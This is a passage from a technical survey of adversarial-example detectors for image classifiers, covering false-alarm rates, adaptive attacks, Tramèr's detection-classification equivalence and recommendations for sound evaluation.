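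Evidence on noisy or corrupted inputs is limited. The noisy copies in SID's training data are only mildly disturbed, because random noise moves an image towards the boundary much less than an attack of the same size does. Neither study's main experiments include fog, blur, poor lighting or photographs from a different camera. These changes can lower the margins of many images at once.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how such conditions could affect detection. Wang and colleagues' detector uses a label change rate of about 6% as its threshold, which corresponds to a margin of 1.56 times the typical swing. An image with a margin of 4 and a swing of 1.5 has an expected rate of 0.4%, well below the threshold. If fog halves the margin, the expected rate rises to 9% and the detector should flag the image, even though the classifier still labels it correctly.

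### How many alarms are right

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images and one in a thousand is adversarial. With neuron inversion on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' detector catches 90.6% of attacks and wrongly flags 26% of correctly labelled natural images. If the classifier labelled every natural image correctly, the alarms would be:

- adversarial: 1,000 × 0.906 = 906
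- natural: 999,000 × 0.26 = 259,740

Of the 260,646 alarms, 906 would be correct, or about 0.35%. Someone checking them by hand would go through nearly 290 images for each attack found. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. About 1.4% of alarms would be correct at the rates reported for HASI on confident VGG16 attacks, which are 84% detection and 6% false positives.

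The share of the mutation detector's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one image in ten were adversarial, it would be about 28%. The detector is therefore more useful for a system under constant attack, such as a filter for banned images, than for one that attackers rarely target.

Mislabelled natural images add more alarms. GoogLeNet gets 9.5% of test images wrong. Wang and colleagues don't state in their text how many of these the detector flags, but the figure can be estimated. The 90.6% is an average over five groups on CIFAR-10, and detection was close to 100% for JSMA and DeepFool, so the other three groups must average about 85%. If the detector flags 85% of mislabelled images, the million inputs divide as follows:

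| Type of input | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 906 |
| Natural, wrong label | 94,905 | 80,669 |
| Natural, right label | 904,095 | 235,065 |

The false positive rate over all natural inputs is then about 32%, and only 0.29% of alarms point to an attack.

### Detecting errors instead of attacks

The results in the same table look better if the aim is to find wrong labels, whatever caused them. About 26% of the flagged images have a wrong label, compared with 9.6% of all images and about 2.1% of those that pass. Rejecting every flagged image would cut the error rate by more than three quarters, but the service would give no answer for 32% of its inputs.

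That may be worthwhile if a person can handle the rejected cases and a mistake could do serious harm, as with medical scans. A doctor needs to know that a scan's label is unreliable, more than whether an attacker caused this. But a company that suspends users for attacking its classifier needs to know the cause, and it could not rely on this signal because nearly all the alarms would involve innocent users.

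The classifier's own confidence, though, is an alternative to boundary sensitivity for detecting errors, and it takes little computation. Bahat and colleagues compared several ways of separating wrong labels from right ones on natural images. STL-10 is another ten-class photograph dataset.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top class | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
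| Dropout | 0.803 | 0.834 | not tested |
| Change in probabilities after a flip | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Small network trained on five transformations | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The figures are AUCs. Dropout did no better than the top probability from a single pass, as the formula predicts if the swing is about the same for all natural images. Wang and colleagues' AUC of 0.92 for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images is higher than any in the table, but they used a different dataset and did not report how well the top probability does on it. It is therefore unclear whether their hundreds of mutants detect these images any better.

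The flip test distinguishes attacks from ordinary mistakes better than the label change rate does. In Bahat and colleagues' ImageNet data, the change after a flip was usually larger for adversarial images than for ordinary mistakes, so a high threshold can single out the attacks. They suggest rejecting the attacks first, then using the trained network to find ordinary mistakes among the remaining images.

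A defender could also watch the overall share of flagged inputs instead of judging each alarm, but bad weather could raise that share just as an attack could. In the example, the detector flags about 32% of natural inputs. If a tenth of the traffic became adversarial, the share would rise to about 37%, a change that would be easy to detect over 10,000 inputs. But if fog lowered the classifier's accuracy to 70%, the share would rise to about 44% without any attack, even if the correctly labelled images became no more sensitive.

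## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Almost all the detection results so far come from adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier. A detector-aware attacker also knows the detector and looks for an input that gets past both. In the original mutation study, Wang and colleagues used no attacks that take the label change rate into account, and they did not list an informed attacker among the threats to the study's validity. Pu and colleagues write that earlier detectors are vulnerable to attacks designed for them, but they tested their own detector only with a toolkit's default attacks.

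### What a guarantee would require

For boundary sensitivity to work against every attacker, the following would have to hold for nearly every natural input x that the classifier labels correctly:

no input within distance ε of x is both mislabelled and stable under the boundary change

"Stable" here means a label change rate below the detector's threshold or, for SID, a difference vector that the detector accepts as natural.

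The condition covers all nearby inputs, not only those that known attacks produce. Under the usual limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so one image has up to about 10^3780 altered versions. A test with five attacks examines five of these versions, and none of the attacks is designed to find stable ones.

The two theorems about SID do not establish the condition either. Each assumes one fixed rule for altering inputs and bounds the probability of a large difference on inputs drawn at random. In the two-class example used earlier for the affine theorem, the condition fails for large enough ε, because moving an input along x₁ alone leaves the difference vector unchanged. With a = 2, the centre of the first class, (2, 2), is 2.83 from the primal boundary, while mislabelled inputs with the same x₂ begin 4 away from that centre. The attacker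 therefore has to change the input 1.41 times as much as without the detector, but the detector cannot stop the attack.

### SID's own test

*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* includes a test against an attacker who knows everything about both the classifier and SID. It uses 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and a ResNet classifier. These are the AUCs:

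| Attack used to train SID | CIFAR-10, unaware attacker | CIFAR-10, aware attacker | SVHN, unaware attacker | SVHN, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, large changes | 0.9981 | 0.9831 | 0.9851 | 0.9813 |
| BIM, small changes | 0.9717 | 0.9631 | 0.9565 | 0.9513 |
| FGSM, large changes | 0.9613 | 0.9347 | 0.9837 | 0.9653 |
| FGSM, small changes | 0.8793 | 0.8774 | 0.8388 | 0.8235 |

The largest fall is 2.7 points, and the paper concludes that SID shows promising robustness. But it does not report how many of the altered images the classifier mislabelled. AUC also averages over inputs, so it can be 0.983 even if the detector rates 1.7% of the adversarial examples as more natural than every natural image. Those examples would pass at any usable threshold.

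An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of security because a better attack may succeed. The measured AUC is therefore an upper limit on the AUC against the best possible attacker, and past results give little reason to expect the two to be close. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the designers of all thirteen had tried to test them against informed attackers. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues re-evaluated SID against an informed attacker, and its AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

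### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A detector has the advantage of not needing to find the right label, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited. The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it, and uses two error rates:

- The risk is the share of natural inputs that the system mislabels or rejects.
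- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of natural inputs for which the system either makes such an error or accepts and mislabels some input within ε.

Suppose a system has risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The theorem states that one can then build a classifier that never rejects, with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. For an input z, the new classifier works as follows:

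1. Run the original system. If it accepts z, use its label.
2. If it rejects z, search within ε/2 of z for any input that it accepts, and use that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the original system is robust up to distance ε on a natural input x, and let z be an altered version of x within ε/2 of it. If the system accepts z, its label is right, because z is within ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search in step 2 must find an input the system accepts, because x is accepted and lies within ε/2 of z. The search may find an input other than x, but that input is at most ε/2 from z and so at most ε from x, which means its label is also right. The factor of two comes from adding the distance between x and z to the distance between z and the input found.

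Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. Two flipped bits never turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors but can correct only one.

A second theorem goes in the opposite direction, showing that a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 can be turned into a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. The theorem is stated for any metric, but the proof relies on there being a point halfway between two inputs, which is true for the L2 and L∞ norms.

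This second detector performs exactly the closeness test that mutants approximate. Such a test is useful only if most natural images lie farther from a boundary than the rejection distance. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured, a detector that rejected every input within an L2 distance of 0.25 of a boundary would reject nearly all natural images. On their adversarially trained network, it would raise robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5 from 65.4% to at least 79.93%, if the measured accuracies held against every attack. But accuracy on unaltered images could fall from 90.83% to 79.93%, because the detector would reject natural images near the boundary.

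### What this means for large claimed gains

The first theorem gives a way to check a detector's claims. A detector that reports 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 also implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best comparable classifier in 2021 reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers that were more robust than the best then known. Four of the 12 have appeared earlier as rivals to boundary sensitivity:

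| Detector | Dataset | ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |

Classifiers have improved since then, but some of these claims would still be exceptional. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 collection reaches 75.28% at 8/255, below the 81% implied by the Mahalanobis detector's claim at the larger limit of 10/255.

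Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, Tramèr estimated it by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For Wang and colleagues' detector, with neuron inversion on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 100 − 26 − 9.4 − 9.5, or about 55%. The true figure could be higher because this counts some images twice. But it cannot exceed 67%, even if the detector catches every attack, because GoogLeNet labels 90.5% of natural images correctly and the detector accepts 74% of those. That claim is unremarkable and easily passes Tramèr's check, but Bunzel's best network has higher robust accuracy at 8/255 without rejecting any images.

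The theorem does not prove that the 12 claims are false. Step 2 of the construction requires a search that is impractical for a deep network, and perhaps a classifier with unlimited computing time could be far more robust than current ones. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but much less on new ones. The construction needs no extra training data, so a detector that implies a far more robust classifier would still be surprising.

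If no classifier can achieve a given accuracy and robustness at distance ε, no detector can achieve them at distance 2ε. The published corollary gives ε/2, which appears to be a slip, since the theorem supports only 2ε. The argument doesn't cover attacks that place a patch on an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) also proved that detecting attacks and withstanding them are equivalent for classification, in a model where attacker and defender both have limited resources. The equivalence does not extend to generative tasks, where one input can have many correct outputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task where attacks can be withstood but not detected.

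### Random mutants

Wang and colleagues' detector can generate new mutants for each input, so defenders can reply that an attacker cannot plan for them in advance.

Drawing new mutants would rarely expose an adversarial example with a low label change rate, because the rate is an average over many mutants and varies little from one set to another. If an input's true rate is 2%, its measured rate over 500 mutants will usually be between 1% and 3%, well below the 6% threshold. Choosing mutants at random keeps the attacker from knowing which ones the defender will use, but it doesn't make stable, mislabelled inputs any rarer.

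Fresh randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose the detector misses a certain input 5% of the time, independently at each attempt. The chance that it misses at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A detector with a fixed set of mutants gives the same answer for that input every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues found this effect in randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). They also fixed the random noise in three defences and attacked both versions of each. Two were about as robust as before. The third uses an image generator to clean up the input. Its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but recovered fully when it alternated between three patterns. None of the three defences is a mutation detector, so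 this evidence is indirect.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports the use of fixed draws by proving that a majority vote over enough of them will, with high probability, perform nearly as well as the original random classifier. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible altered inputs. If an image has 10^3780 possible altered versions, the natural logarithm is about 8,700, so the guarantee may require thousands of mutants rather than 500, depending on a constant.

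Theorists have also disagreed about whether randomness helps classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) showed that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better. Its method reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that with two classes, for any randomized classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. The two results are compatible because the better deterministic classifier may be of a different kind from those in the random mixture. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that later work found existing defenses that use such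 mixtures more vulnerable than their designers had claimed. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the theory covers only two classes.

The best theoretical case for acting after the input arrives comes from *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a version of the cryptographic paper revised in October 2026. The paper proves that a defence that does more computation after receiving an input can be strictly stronger than any fixed, published model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, so it does not show that drawing mutants at that stage would protect an image classifier.

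### Secrets and limited knowledge

A defender could also keep part of the detector secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker may know the method but not the key. The paper does not address an attacker who knows both.

For a mutation detector, the secret key would be the choice of neurons to invert. An attacker may not need to guess which of the roughly 10^108 possible sets of 40 neurons was chosen from GoogLeNet's 7,914, because a different set of mutants gives nearly the same label change rate. A secret second classifier, as in SID, keeps more information from the attacker, because two trained networks can differ in ways that do not average out. But some adversarial examples also fool networks that the attacker never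 saw.

Assuming that the attacker has limited knowledge can still be reasonable. An attacker who sees only a service's final answers has less information than one who has downloaded the model. Results based on this assumption apply only to attackers with that limited knowledge, and no longer hold if the model or the key leaks.

### Raising the attacker's costs

A detector that an informed attacker can beat may still be useful if beating it requires visible changes. Bahat and colleagues tested this for their flip detector and two variants on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker wanted a particular wrong label. The "sharpened" versions give more weight to the few highest-scoring classes when comparing predictions.

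| Detector and attacker | Attacks that got past | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, unaware attacker | 2% | 0.75 |
| Flip, aware attacker | 100% | 1.64 |
| Sharpened flip, aware attacker | 53% | 7.54 |
| Sharpened zoom, aware attacker | 55% | 6.84 |
| Sharpened shift, aware attacker | 84% | 4.17 |

The sharpened flip test blocked nearly half the attacks. The rest had to change the image visibly, by about ten times as much as when the attacker was unaware of the detector. When attackers accepted any wrong label, however, the average change was only 1.4, which people could not easily see. Dropout increased the required change by less. Bahat and colleagues report that in earlier tests, informed attackers needed a somewhat visible change to beat dropout on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

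Combining defences can make attacks even harder. *Attack as Defense* (2021) paired an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a detector that attacks each input again. With changes limited to an L2 norm of 1.6, the detector cut the attack success rate from 72% to zero at the lowest confidence setting, and the rate never exceeded 3% at higher settings. The defences complement each other because confident mistakes are harder for the detector to catch but require larger changes, which the trained network resists. However, the paper tested only one kind of informed attack and dismissed a more direct kind as infeasible without trying it.

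### What a sound evaluation reports

The main result should be the robust risk with detection, measured against attackers who know the whole system, at a stated norm and perturbation limit. This risk counts false alarms, ordinary mistakes and successful attacks, so a detector cannot score well by rejecting most inputs. An AUC alone can't be converted into this figure. If a paper reports separate rates, it should give the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector at a low, fixed false positive rate.

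The report should also show how the attack's success rate changes as the perturbation limit grows. Every detector must eventually fail, because the attacker can replace the image with a natural one from another class. If the success rate stays low even at limits that allow this, the attack is too weak to test the detector. Tramèr found such a case on MNIST, where a detector missed at most 5% of attacks by informed attackers at an L2 limit of 8.9, with a false positive rate of up to 20%. That limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of another class.

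Comparing the result with the best robust classifier at the same perturbation limit shows whether rejecting inputs gains anything, and comparing it with the best one at half that limit shows whether the claim would imply a breakthrough in robust classification. For a randomized detector, evaluators should also test a version with fixed mutants and state how many attempts each attacker gets.

The security of a detector based on the label change rate depends on whether the lowest rate among mislabelled inputs within the limit stays above the detector's threshold of about 6%. The most direct evidence would be the lowest rate that evaluators can find among those inputs. Wang and colleagues' figure of 47.7% for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 is an average over images that were not chosen for their stability.
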